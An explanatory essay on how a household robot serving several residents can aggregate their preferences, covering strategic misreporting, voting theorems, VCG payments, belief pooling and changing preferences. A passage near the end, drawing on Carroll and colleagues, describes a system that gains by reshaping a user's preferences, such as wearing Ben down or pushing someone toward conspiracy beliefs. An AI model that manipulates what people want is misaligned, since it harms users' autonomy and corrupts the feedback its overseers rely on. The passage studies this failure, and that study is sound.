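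In simulations, the model reproduced the main trends in the Space Invaders ratings. But Ahmad and Fukuchi designed it with those trends in mind and collected no new data, so its predictions remain untested. It also assumes that equal help is perfectly fair, whatever people need. A robot that used the model in the hallway would predict that Chloe sees bias whenever it gives Ana an arm to hold across the wet floor, even though Chloe can see why Ana needs it.

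## What if users misstate their preferences?

A user who understands how the robot adds up the scores can try to change its choice by misreporting their weights. Suppose Ben reports weights of 0.1 for safety, 0.8 for quiet and 0.1 for cleanliness. The robot then mops instead of vacuuming. Measured by the residents' true weights, Ben gains 0.43, while Ana and Chloe lose a total of 0.51. If Ana responds by claiming to care only about safety, the robot vacuums again.

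| Reports | Vacuum | Mop |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| Ben exaggerates | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| Ana responds | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| Everyone exaggerates as much as possible | 2.00 | 1.80 |

In the last row, Ben puts all his weight on quiet, and Ana and Chloe put all of theirs on cleanliness. Ana cares most about safety, but the vacuum beats the mop by 0.5 on cleanliness and only 0.4 on safety, so overstating cleanliness helps her more than overstating safety would. The robot makes the same choice as it would if everyone were honest. But the three profiles it will use for the next decision now give no weight to safety, including the risk that Ana falls.

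Changing the aggregation rule doesn't reliably help. The Nash product favours mopping when everyone is honest, but if Ana claims to care only about cleanliness, vacuuming wins by 0.24 to 0.22. The two actions tie under the Borda count, and Ana can break the tie by ranking mopping last. Maximin is safer in this case, because no false weights from Ana or Chloe can make vacuuming win. Ana could still succeed by also lying about the attribute scores, for example by claiming that a mopped floor is as dangerous to her as a puddle.

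### What the theorems rule out

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes gives voters a reason to misstate their preferences. Their theorem, a relative of Arrow's, applies to a robot that picks one action from the users' rankings without using chance. It assumes that users may rank the actions in any order and that at least three actions can win. Under these conditions, either one user always gets their favourite among the actions that can win, or there are situations where a user can gain by submitting a false ranking.

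Gibbard's 1973 theorem also covers robots that use weights, grades or demonstrations. Gibbard called a procedure straightforward if each user has a submission that is best whatever the others submit. He proved that if chance plays no part and at least three results are possible, only a dictatorship is straightforward.

In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that use chance. The straightforward ones are essentially mixtures of procedures in which one user chooses from a fixed menu and procedures with only two possible results. For example, the robot could pick a resident at random and do what that resident likes best, or pick two actions at random and hold a majority vote between them. In the hallway, either method gives a two-thirds chance of vacuuming and a one-third chance of mopping. The expected total is 1.97, so removing the incentive to lie lowers the total by only 0.03 here.

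These theorems don't apply when the robot has only two actions, because a majority vote then gives nobody a reason to lie. They also require a wide range of possible preferences, which the hallway example lacks. As long as everybody shares the same attribute scores, mopping can't be anyone's last choice, because under any weights it scores at least 0.5 and the scores for vacuuming and waiting add up to 1. Preferences are therefore single-peaked along the line from vacuuming through mopping to waiting. The robot can ask for each resident's favourite and pick the middle answer in that order, which is vacuuming. Ben gains nothing by claiming to prefer waiting, because the middle answer stays the same. But this rule ignores how much his call matters, and residents could gain by lying if they can report their own attribute scores.

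The theorems prove that opportunities to lie exist, but not that users can find them. Ben can easily find his. If the others are honest, exaggerating his need for quiet can at worst make the robot wait instead of mopping, which leaves him only 0.03 worse off.

### Several people teaching one robot

A robot that learns from demonstrations might seem harder to fool, since people have to act instead of just claiming something. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this case. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person without knowing at first what that person wants. Both benefit from the same outcomes, so the person has every reason to teach the robot well. With several people, the game goes as follows:

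1. Each person has a private reward function, which the robot can't see.
2. Each person demonstrates how to do the task and gets some reward from doing it.
3. The robot infers reward functions from the demonstrations.
4. The robot combines them with a social welfare function, such as the sum or the minimum, and acts to maximise it.

Each person's payoff is α times the value of their own demonstrations plus (1 − α) times the value of what the robot does later. If α is small, demonstrations are little more than votes, and Gibbard's theorems apply.

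Fickinger and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two people on a five-by-six grid. The squares differed in three features, and each demonstration lasted 40 steps. The robot inferred a single reward function from both demonstrations using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which applies the logistic choice model to whole routes. The second person gave the three features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second did best with an honest demonstration, but when the first person cared only about the third feature, a computer search found a misleading route that served the second person better.

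The manipulation works because this learning method makes the robot encounter each feature about as often as the average demonstrator did. Suppose Ben wants the robot to spend 20 steps in quiet areas, and Ana's demonstration spends 10 there. If Ben demonstrates 30, the average is 20. In general, with N people, the ideal misleading demonstration has a feature count of

N × (the count you want) − (the sum of everyone else's counts)

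If nobody could produce that count, the manipulator gets as close as possible. The search assumes that the manipulator knows the other person's demonstration. It also aims for the right feature counts instead of directly maximising the value of the robot's behaviour to the manipulator, so it shows that a beneficial lie exists but doesn't find the best one. A robot that kept separate profiles would prevent this manipulation, but Gibbard's theorem would still apply.

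### When honest behaviour pays

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, propose learning from behaviour that matters to the people themselves. If Ben has to live with the result of his demonstration, a misleading one costs him something. They call a mechanism "collegial" when people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. Person i then chooses a demonstration τ_i to maximise

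β R_i(τ_i) + E[R_i(robot's behaviour)]

where β is how much the direct results of the demonstration matter compared with what the robot does later. If rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, every mechanism is straightforward once β > M. For other rewards, the condition is β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best.

When the task is a single choice, a user who gives a misleading demonstration loses at least βγ and gains at most M, so misleading the robot never benefits them if βγ is larger than M. Fickinger and colleagues define M and γ for single steps. In a longer task, one misleading demonstration can affect everything the robot does, so both have to be defined in terms of the value of a whole run.

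In the hallway, the highest score is Ana's 0.90, and the smallest gap is Ben's 0.03 between mopping and waiting, so the bound is 0.90/0.03 = 30. This bound is cautious because Ben can gain at most 0.43 by misleading the robot. If he waits during a call when he would rather mop, he loses 0.03 and may convince the robot that he needs more quiet than he does. To have no incentive to lie, he must care more than 14 times as much about his own clean-ups as about the robot's. Roughly, he would have to deal with 15 spills himself for each one the robot handles, but people buy a cleaning robot so they can clean less.

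The condition is easier to meet when the best option is clearly better than the second best. Ana, who prefers vacuuming to mopping by 0.30, needs a β of only 3 under the same formula. But she can't lift the vacuum, so her demonstrations would mislead the robot anyway. The method seems better suited to a workshop where people do most of the work and a robot occasionally joins in, or to learning from how residents set the heating when they are home alone.

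A smaller β still gives some protection. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters choosing among three options by plurality, each with utilities that sum to 1. They calculate that a voter could sometimes gain by lying under a third of possible utility functions when β = 0, and under a ninth when β = 1. In their gridworld, however, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

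Watching people for longer also makes lying more expensive, but only if their own choices continue to have consequences. The first paper proves that if someone makes more than

R*/((1 − g)Δ)

choices, then any strategy in which less than a fraction g of those choices are honest is worse than an honest one. R* is the reward for that person's best action, and Δ is the gap between it and the next best. For Ben and g = 0.9, this is 0.73/(0.1 × 0.03), or about 243 choices. The theorem also assumes that the robot acts only once afterwards. If the robot then cleans the house for years, Ben has much more to gain from misleading it.

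A robot can similarly discourage users from misstating their preferences by using the same profile when a user is alone. If Ben has falsely reported a weight of 0.8 for quiet, the robot will wait when he would rather it mopped, and he loses 0.03 each time. That is much less than the 0.43 he gains whenever the lie changes the choice for the group. The lie would hurt him more if the robot used the profile for many decisions in which giving quiet too much weight would seriously inconvenience him, such as whether to clean his room while he is elsewhere but within earshot.

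Another drawback of honest demonstrations is that they show people's favourite actions but not the compromises they would accept. Fickinger and colleagues give an example in which one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it.

They propose letting people take turns controlling the robot, which carries out an action for a person only the first time that person chooses it, so people work down their rankings. Earlier choices earn more points. At the end, the robot picks an action with a probability proportional to its points, but it may stop early and choose completely at random. The method has a proven limit on how much welfare it can lose in the worst case. But in the hallway, the robot would wait about 27% of the time, even though all three residents prefer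 mopping. The method would also need a new spill for every turn.

### Do people exploit these opportunities?

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had 120 people in groups of five divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each member had a preferred division and earned more the closer the group's division was to it. Some groups used the mean of their members' proposals, which is the same arithmetic as averaging the residents' attribute weights. Averaging the weights ranks the actions in the same order as adding the residents' scores.

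When groups took the mean of their members' proposals, none of the 288 results matched what honest proposals would have produced. People exaggerated most when it was easy to see how to do so. Other groups took the median proposal for each project and rescaled the three medians to add up to 100, and 39 of their 288 results matched the honest ones. These counts overstate how dishonest people were, because one false proposal can change a group's result. But individual proposals were also honest more often under the median than under the mean.

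The hallway medians are 0.3 for safety, 0.2 for quiet and 0.2 for cleanliness, or 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29 after rescaling. With these weights the robot vacuums, and no weights Ben could report would change that. Rescaling does create other opportunities to gain by lying. In one of the experiment's set-ups, a member who wanted a 20/20/60 split could get exactly that by proposing 35/35/30 if everyone else was honest. No participant managed to exploit this. If such lies are hard to find, a household robot may work nearly as well as if they didn't exist, though users could ask a chatbot to find them.

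The participants were strangers playing for money, with preferences that the experimenters had assigned. Outside the laboratory, people also adjust their behaviour when they know a system is learning from it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 750 people used a custom music player. Participants who were told that the algorithm mainly responded to "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who thought it mainly responded to listening time. Nearly half of the participants reported behaving strategically on real platforms, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. This undermines the idea that a robot can get honest data just by watching people. It isn't evidence that they would mislead a robot at a housemate's expense, because they were trying to improve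 their own recommendations.

People have also deliberately misled a shared system. In 2016, users took less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where writing such comments has consequences.

### Paying for influence

Economists' standard remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. The robot picks the action with the highest total score, and each user pays for the loss that their participation causes the others. Ben's and Chloe's scores add up to 1.32 for mopping and 1.10 for vacuuming, so the robot would mop if Ana did not take part. Her participation changes the choice to vacuuming, so she pays the difference of 0.22. By the same reasoning, Chloe pays 0.13, and Ben pays nothing because the robot would vacuum without him. If Ben exaggerated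 to make the robot mop, he would gain 0.43 but have to pay 0.51.

Each user then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, provided that everyone values money in the same way as the scores. That is a strong assumption in a home. If one unit of score is worth 10 euros, Ana pays 2.20 euros for a safer floor, which she may need only because she is frail. The robot can't give the money to Ben, since he could then exaggerate to increase what the others owe. Ana and Chloe can also cheat together. If both claim to care only about cleanliness, the robot would still vacuum if either one's report were removed, so neither pays anything.

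In *smartSDH*, Konstantakopoulos, Hamilton and colleagues (2020) tried a version of VCG for five months with 27 people who shared office lighting. Participants chose among three brightness levels and stated how many points they would pay to have their favourite instead of each alternative. To avoid making anyone worse off, the system gave everybody a base number of points and subtracted the costs that the others reported. Points counted towards gift cards and catered lunches.

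Average satisfaction with the lighting fell from 3.44 out of 5 in the first seven weeks to 2.94 and 2.96 in the two later periods. Satisfaction with the rewards also fell, and a few people said they were "too busy" to keep reporting their preferences. The experiment had no comparison group, so the mechanism may not have caused these declines. The lights were also dimmer than usual, using 35% less energy than at full brightness, which could explain some of the complaints. The experiment couldn't show whether people reported honestly, because nobody knew their true preferences, but it suggests that people in a household would soon get tired of bidding on every spill.

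### Coarser answers and fixed budgets

The robot can also prevent exaggeration by never asking how strongly anyone feels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that take a yes-or-no vote on each question the system will face. If an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely, nobody gains by voting dishonestly. Majority voting meets this condition, and so does following a randomly chosen person on each question. The result assumes that a person's welfare adds up across questions and that each vote affects only the question it is about. A robot that infers Ben's weights from his votes and applies them to other decisions could give him a reason to lie again.

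Choosing a person at random gives a strong preference no more weight than a weak one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of total welfare has no upper limit in the worst case, which occurs when a few people care intensely and most others weakly prefer the opposite. The loss was limited on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, because the data didn't have this pattern. Most of those questions are about what should happen to strangers. In a home, the pattern is ordinary, such as when one person badly needs quiet and two others mildly want a clean floor.

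Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) earlier found a similar trade-off in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's choices between its possible behaviours. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they prove that a single strategic person can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with k people, any method under which nobody gains by lying may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare. For three residents that is a third, although the random draw in the hallway loses less than 2%.

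Their own method estimates each person's weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person gives more answers, provided those answers cover the behaviours the robot might choose. But this guarantee requires that the robot can vary each feature independently. The hallway robot can't, because its most thorough way of cleaning is also its loudest.

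*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that if one language model is trained to maximise the total welfare that several groups report, and the groups make no payments, honest reporting is usually not a group's best strategy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, still treats collecting feedback robustly from people who answer strategically as an unsolved problem. For shared thermostats, *Strategy-proof thermal comfort voting in buildings* proposes voting schemes that remove the incentive to lie about comfort, but evaluates them only in simulation.

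A fixed budget of influence limits how far users can exaggerate. The attribute weights already work this way, since they must sum to 1 and Ben can't give every attribute a high weight. Participants in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment still exaggerated under a fixed budget, but a budget that covers many decisions should work better. If each resident gets 100 points a month, the points Ben uses on the vacuum are no longer available when the robot is deciding whether to run the dishwasher at night. Points also avoid a problem with payments, which can give richer residents more influence.

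Users can still gain from some strategic behaviour under a budget. Chloe could save her points whenever she expects Ana to spend enough to get the vacuum for both of them. Ana might also run out of points just before a dangerous spill, so the household should protect her safety with a fixed limit instead of making her spend points on it.

### Steering the result with honest answers

Even if every user is honest, whoever decides what to ask them can influence the result. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, describe two honest people who each have time to judge one chatbot response. Past answers suggest that Alice is stricter about health and Bob about politics. Giving Alice the response about health and Bob the one about politics produces more "unsafe" judgements than swapping them.

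One test of this used existing safety ratings by 104 people and assigned each person three conversations. The number of ratings per conversation and the balance between men and women stayed the same. Choosing the raters strategically raised the share of new conversations that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 16% to 72% on one set of conversations, but only from 0% to 5% on another. In both cases, checking how many questions each person answered would not reveal that the raters had been chosen strategically.

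A household robot that pools its users' answers has the same weakness. A manufacturer that wanted to promote a powerful vacuum could have the robot ask Ana about noise and Chloe about dirt. Ana would honestly say that she hardly minds noise, and Chloe that she minds dirt a lot. Keeping a separate profile for each user makes this harder, as long as the robot asks every resident about every attribute. In a test with videos of road hazards, Liu and colleagues found that fixing some of the assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored past answers, reduced how far the collector could push the model's scores up or down.

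## What if users disagree about the facts, or change their minds?

Honest users with settled wishes can still rank the actions differently because they expect different outcomes. Ben prefers mopping to waiting by 0.03 if mopping leaves a 3% chance that someone slips. If he thought the chance was 4%, the safety score for mopping would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Mopping would then be worth 0.69 to him and waiting 0.70, so he would prefer waiting. His weights are the same in both cases, but a robot that saw only his choice might conclude that he had begun to care more about quiet.

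The choice for the group is just as sensitive. With equal person weights, mopping beats vacuuming whenever the chance of a slip on a mopped floor is below about 2.7%. The residents could argue about how much Ben's call matters when they actually disagree about how likely a slip is.

### Whose probabilities?

Suppose Ana thinks the chance of a slip after mopping is 5%, while Ben and Chloe think it is 1%, the same as after vacuuming. The robot estimates 3%. Everyone agrees about the other two actions, so vacuuming's total is still 2.00.

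| Probabilities used | Chance of a slip after mopping | Total for mopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's | 3% | 1.92 | Vacuum |
| The users' average | 2.3% | 2.08 | Mop |
| Each user's own | 5%, 1%, 1% | 1.84 | Vacuum |

The robot may have data from thousands of floors but none about Ana's slippers. Averaging the users' estimates uses what the household knows, but it gives a guess as much weight as an informed estimate.

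Some theory supports using each user's own probabilities. *Foundations for group decision analysis* derives a rule in which the group's expected utility is a weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities, even if they have different events and consequences in mind. If everyone prefers one action, this rule never ranks another above it. But it also gives more influence to the forecasts of people who care more. Ana's weight for safety is 3.5 times Ben's, so her forecast counts 3.5 times as much as his, even though caring more about falls doesn't make her better at predicting them.

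### A bet on the colour of a cake

Fixed person weights cause another problem when the robot learns something before it acts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

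The robot could halve the cake, which gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this plan.

No fixed weights can reproduce the plan if the robot applies them after seeing the cake. Once the robot knows the colour, the users' predictions no longer affect the scores. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice everything scores 30r, halving the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). When r is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. When r is higher, Alice always gets all of it, and when r is lower, Bob does. At exactly two thirds, halving ties with giving Alice everything, and the robot could let the colour break the tie, but Bob would never expect more than 20. At exactly one third, halving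 ties with giving Bob everything, and Alice would never expect more than 20.

### How priorities must shift

Critch and Russell prove a general result about policies, which are rules that specify what to do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one user's expected utility without lowering another's, with each user's expectation based on that user's own beliefs. For every such policy there are starting weights a_i such that, at each step t, the robot chooses the action x that maximises

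Σ_i a_i P_i(o₁, …, o_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) E_i(x)

Here o₁ to o_t are the robot's observations so far, and x₁ to x_{t−1} are its past actions. P_i is the probability user i would originally have assigned to those observations, given those actions. E_i(x) is the utility user i would expect from x, given those observations and assuming the robot follows the same policy afterwards. Conversely, if all the starting weights are positive, any policy that meets this condition is Pareto-optimal.

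In practice, the robot updates the weights after each observation:

new weight of user i = old weight × probability that user i gave to the observation

Only the ratios between the weights matter. If Alice and Bob both start at 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, halving it scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5, so the robot gives it to Alice. In longer tasks, the robot updates the weights after each observation, but it has to plan backward, starting with the best last action for every possible history, then the best action before that, and so on.

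The proof treats the weights as probabilities. Because the robot can choose between policies at random, the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex shape, and a Pareto-optimal policy lies on its edge, where some weighted sum is highest. In an imaginary problem, a hidden coin decides whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or works as Bob believes and only his counts. If the coin's odds equal the weights, maximising expected utility in this problem is the same as maximising the weighted sum. A robot facing this problem would use Bayes' rule to estimate which world it was in, and each observation would shift its estimate towards the person who had predicted it better. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's weighted sum as a special case.

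The shifts in weight could be large at home. Suppose Ana keeps her 5% estimate and Ben his 1%, and the robot mops 20 times without anyone slipping. Ben gave this outcome a probability of 0.82 and Ana 0.36, so Ben's weight grows to 2.3 times Ana's. If someone had slipped the first time, Ana's weight would have become five times Ben's. The weights apply to everything the robot does for them, so after 20 safe moppings Ana also has less say over the heating.

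Critch and Russell make an assumption they call critical, which is that all the users know the policy and one another's beliefs, and still disagree after taking those beliefs into account. This rarely holds for disagreements about whether a floor is wet, since people usually change their minds when they hear what someone else has seen. The users must also stay willing to keep to the arrangement after some of them have lost their bets.

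### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and halving produces 40. The bet attracts both people only because they hold conflicting beliefs. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious. One of his examples is a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their old way of life, and the others because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact.

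Similarly, Ana might want a warmer hall and Ben a cooler one, but both might ask the robot to prop open the cellar door. Ana thinks this lets warm air in and Ben thinks it lets warm air out, so one of them will be disappointed.

Mongin argues that a shared preference counts only because of the reasons behind it. When those reasons conflict, an outsider has no reason to follow the agreement, though the conflict doesn't show that the opposite choice is right either. This argument challenges the use of the Pareto principle when people disagree about the facts. It doesn't refute Critch and Russell's theorem, which describes what the principle requires.

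Whether a designer should accept the challenge depends on what the robot is for. Critch and Russell think of owners negotiating a contract, such as a family sharing a team of domestic robots. Owners may refuse to share a robot if the arrangement ignores their beliefs, and adults are free to bet. A robot that looks after people has less reason to arrange bets between them. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) retells a story about two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow contained natural down. They had to cut it open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 for a new one. Each was 90% sure of winning and so expected a profit of $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

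Several tests can detect such cases. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice prefers the bet only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, more strictly require everyone to prefer the option under each person's beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues compare options under every mixture of the users' beliefs, and halving the cake has a higher total than the bet under all of them. But this last test can't decide between mopping and vacuuming, because the total for mopping falls from 2.40 to 1.44 as the chance of a slip after mopping goes from 1% to 5%, while the total for vacuuming stays at 2.00.

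### Can the robot pool beliefs and values separately?

Combining users' forecasts into one shared forecast and their utility functions into one shared utility function, then maximising expected utility, can conflict with the Pareto principle. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They showed that a group must copy one person's beliefs to meet all of these conditions: its beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, it adopts any belief its members all share, and its decisions are always Pareto-optimal.

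*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the conflict with two gentlemen considering a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, not fighting 0 and dying −5. If each is 85% sure of winning, the duel has an expected utility of 0.10 for each, so both want to fight. Averaging their beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning, and their average utility is −2 whoever dies, so a robot that averaged both beliefs and utilities would rank the duel below not fighting.

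They argue only that agreement based on contradictory beliefs can't justify the duel, not that it shouldn't take place. They therefore keep the Pareto principle only for options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If all users are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of the users' probabilities, even though the condition doesn't apply where users disagree about probabilities. The two sets of weights can differ, so the robot can give Chloe's forecasts more weight without giving her interests more weight.

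When new evidence arrives, updating the average of people's probabilities can give a different result from updating each person's probabilities and then averaging. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, has the duellists consider three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first man assigns these probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second assigns 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The averages are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Both men then learn that neither has a better weapon. Updating the averages gives the first man an 83% chance of winning, but updating each man's beliefs and then averaging gives 72%. In Dietrich's example, where the second man doesn't mind dying, this difference decides whether the group favours the duel.

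Geometric pooling avoids the problem. The robot raises each user's probability for a possibility to a power that reflects the user's weight as a forecaster, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to sum to 1. With equal weights, the first man's chance of winning is 80% whether the robot pools before or after the news. Dietrich proves that, given continuity and a weak version of the Pareto principle, a group that follows expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule must pool beliefs this way and values by a weighted sum. But any user with positive weight can rule out a possibility for everyone by giving it a probability of zero.

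*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys these methods and another that keeps a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A set lets the robot represent its uncertainty, but *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone has the same set.

All these formulas discard the reasons for each forecast, which may matter more than the numbers. Mongin illustrates this with coloured balls in an urn, but windows work equally well. Suppose the front and back windows are each open one day in ten, independently, and a through draught needs both open. Ana has seen that the front one is open today, and Ben has seen that the back one is. The robot privately asks each of them how likely a through draught is. Each says 10%, so any average is 10%. But someone who had checked neither window would say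 1%, so the robot can infer that each has seen an open window and that a draught is certain.

Agreement can also be a reason for caution. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), experts expect the same payoff from an option for incompatible reasons, which casts doubt on all of them. If Ana says an unlabelled bottle is safe to use on the floor because it contains soap, and Ben says it is safe because it contains water, the robot should probably leave the bottle alone.

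### When to settle the facts first

As with questions about preferences, checking a disputed fact is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the choice outweighs the time and trouble of checking. Suppose the robot thinks that Ana's estimate of 5% and Ben's of 1% are equally likely to be right. Without a test, it vacuums, for a total of 2.00. If it could learn from a test who is right, it would vacuum if Ana is right and mop if Ben is, for an average of 2.20. The test is worth 0.20 for a single spill, and the robot can use the result for many later ones. It could wet a patch of floor at a quiet time and measure how well a rubber sole grips it. Waiting for falls would be dangerous and also slow, since Ana's estimate would still be quite possible even after 20 floors without a fall.

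The robot can settle some facts by asking the right person. Ben knows when his call is due to end, and Ana can feel whether she is dizzy. For a shared fact, such as how slippery a floor is, the residents should hear one another's reasons before the robot pools their estimates. If they still disagree, the robot can gradually give more weight to the estimates of whoever forecasts better, but it should not change their person weights. Otherwise, if Ana overestimated the risk of falling, she would also lose influence over the heating. When there is no time to check and someone could be badly hurt, the robot should use a cautious estimate.

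### When preferences change

No measurement can settle a disagreement between Ben last winter and Ben now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Always obeying the latest request would make her first one pointless, but always obeying the first would leave her unable to change her mind. When someone asks a household robot to refuse their future requests, it could ask how they want to be able to cancel that instruction.

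For ordinary preferences, the robot can repeat its questions from time to time and give old answers less weight. With a half-life of three months, an answer from a year ago counts one sixteenth as much as one from today. But if Ben answers one question a month, the robot never has more than about five answers' worth of evidence, even if his tastes have been the same for years. It may do better to give all his answers full weight until the recent ones are improbable given his old profile, and then ask him what has changed.

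His explanation matters because different causes call for different responses. If he has a new job with fewer calls, the robot should update its predictions about his day. He may instead have reconsidered Ana's safety, or he may just have been tired when he answered. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral judgements shift over time and argues that a system can't know which shifts to follow without understanding what caused them. Ignoring every shift isn't safe either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system tied closely to people's past preferences becomes more misaligned as their values and surroundings change.

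### When the robot changes what people want

A robot can also cause the change. Suppose that after ten noisy clean-ups Ben gives up on quiet and adopts Chloe's weights. Vacuuming is then worth 0.80 to him instead of 0.30, more than the 0.73 he used to get from mopping. A robot that serves only Ben and counts his satisfaction at each moment loses 0.43 on each of the first ten spills, 4.3 in all, and gains 0.07 on each later one. If it plans for at least 62 more spills, it will do best by wearing him down. (This assumes that the scores of the old and new Ben are comparable, which is as much a judgement as comparing two people.)

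Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which each action can alter both the world and the user's preferences. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate the first step at −100 but each later step at +100, so the total becomes positive at the third step. Planning less far ahead would prevent this but would encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for instance, pleases people immediately but loses their trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

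They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences count:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user develop further |
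| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The user's now, planning one step ahead | Still permits clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that somebody calls correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Relying on initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

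ParetoUD requires a plan to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the user could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it picks one for which any other passing plan that is better by one set of preferences is worse by another. If the robot serves only Ben and inaction means waiting, always vacuuming fails, because the original Ben values it at 0.30 and waiting at 0.70. Always mopping passes, because the original Ben values it at 0.73, and the later Ben values it at 0.59 and waiting at 0.20. If the robot also serves Ana and Chloe, though, this test would let Ben veto vacuuming, as the Nash product does when waiting is the default.

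Asking Ben again wouldn't reveal the problem, because once he has adapted, he will honestly say that he doesn't mind the vacuum. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences may be respecting people's agency or may be shaping what they want. The robot therefore needs a record of what Ben wanted beforehand and an estimate of how his wishes would have developed without its influence. This is hard to estimate for one person, but a manufacturer could compare many households whose robots started with different settings.

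Some influence is acceptable. If a robot helps Ana practise walking and she becomes less afraid of falling, her weight for safety may drop, and she would probably be glad. The robot can ask her before starting whether she wants that change, whereas it did not have Ben's permission to wear him down.

### Users who arrive or leave

A group's preferences can also change when its membership changes, even if nobody changes their mind. If a lodger with the same weights as Ben moves in and counts as much as everyone else, vacuuming totals 2.30 and mopping 2.65, so the robot switches to mopping. Ana and Chloe may resent the result, but a fourth person now has to live with the noise.

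If the person weights are shares that sum to 1, the newcomer's share has to come from the others. Shrinking their shares proportionally preserves every comparison they have already agreed on. One agreement between the newcomer and a resident is then enough to set the newcomer's weight, because the existing agreements link that resident's weight to everyone else's. When someone leaves, the ratios between the remaining people's weights should stay the same. If Ana's and Chloe's weights were linked only through their agreements with Ben, the robot should still keep the ratio between them after he leaves.

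The robot can give a weekend guest the same weight as a resident during the visit, because a short stay already limits the total effect on the guest. Choosing a newcomer's weight is harder with Critch and Russell's shifting weights, because their theorem assumes a fixed set of users. Someone who moves in after 20 safe floors hasn't won or lost any of the earlier bets, and the theorem gives no starting weight for them.

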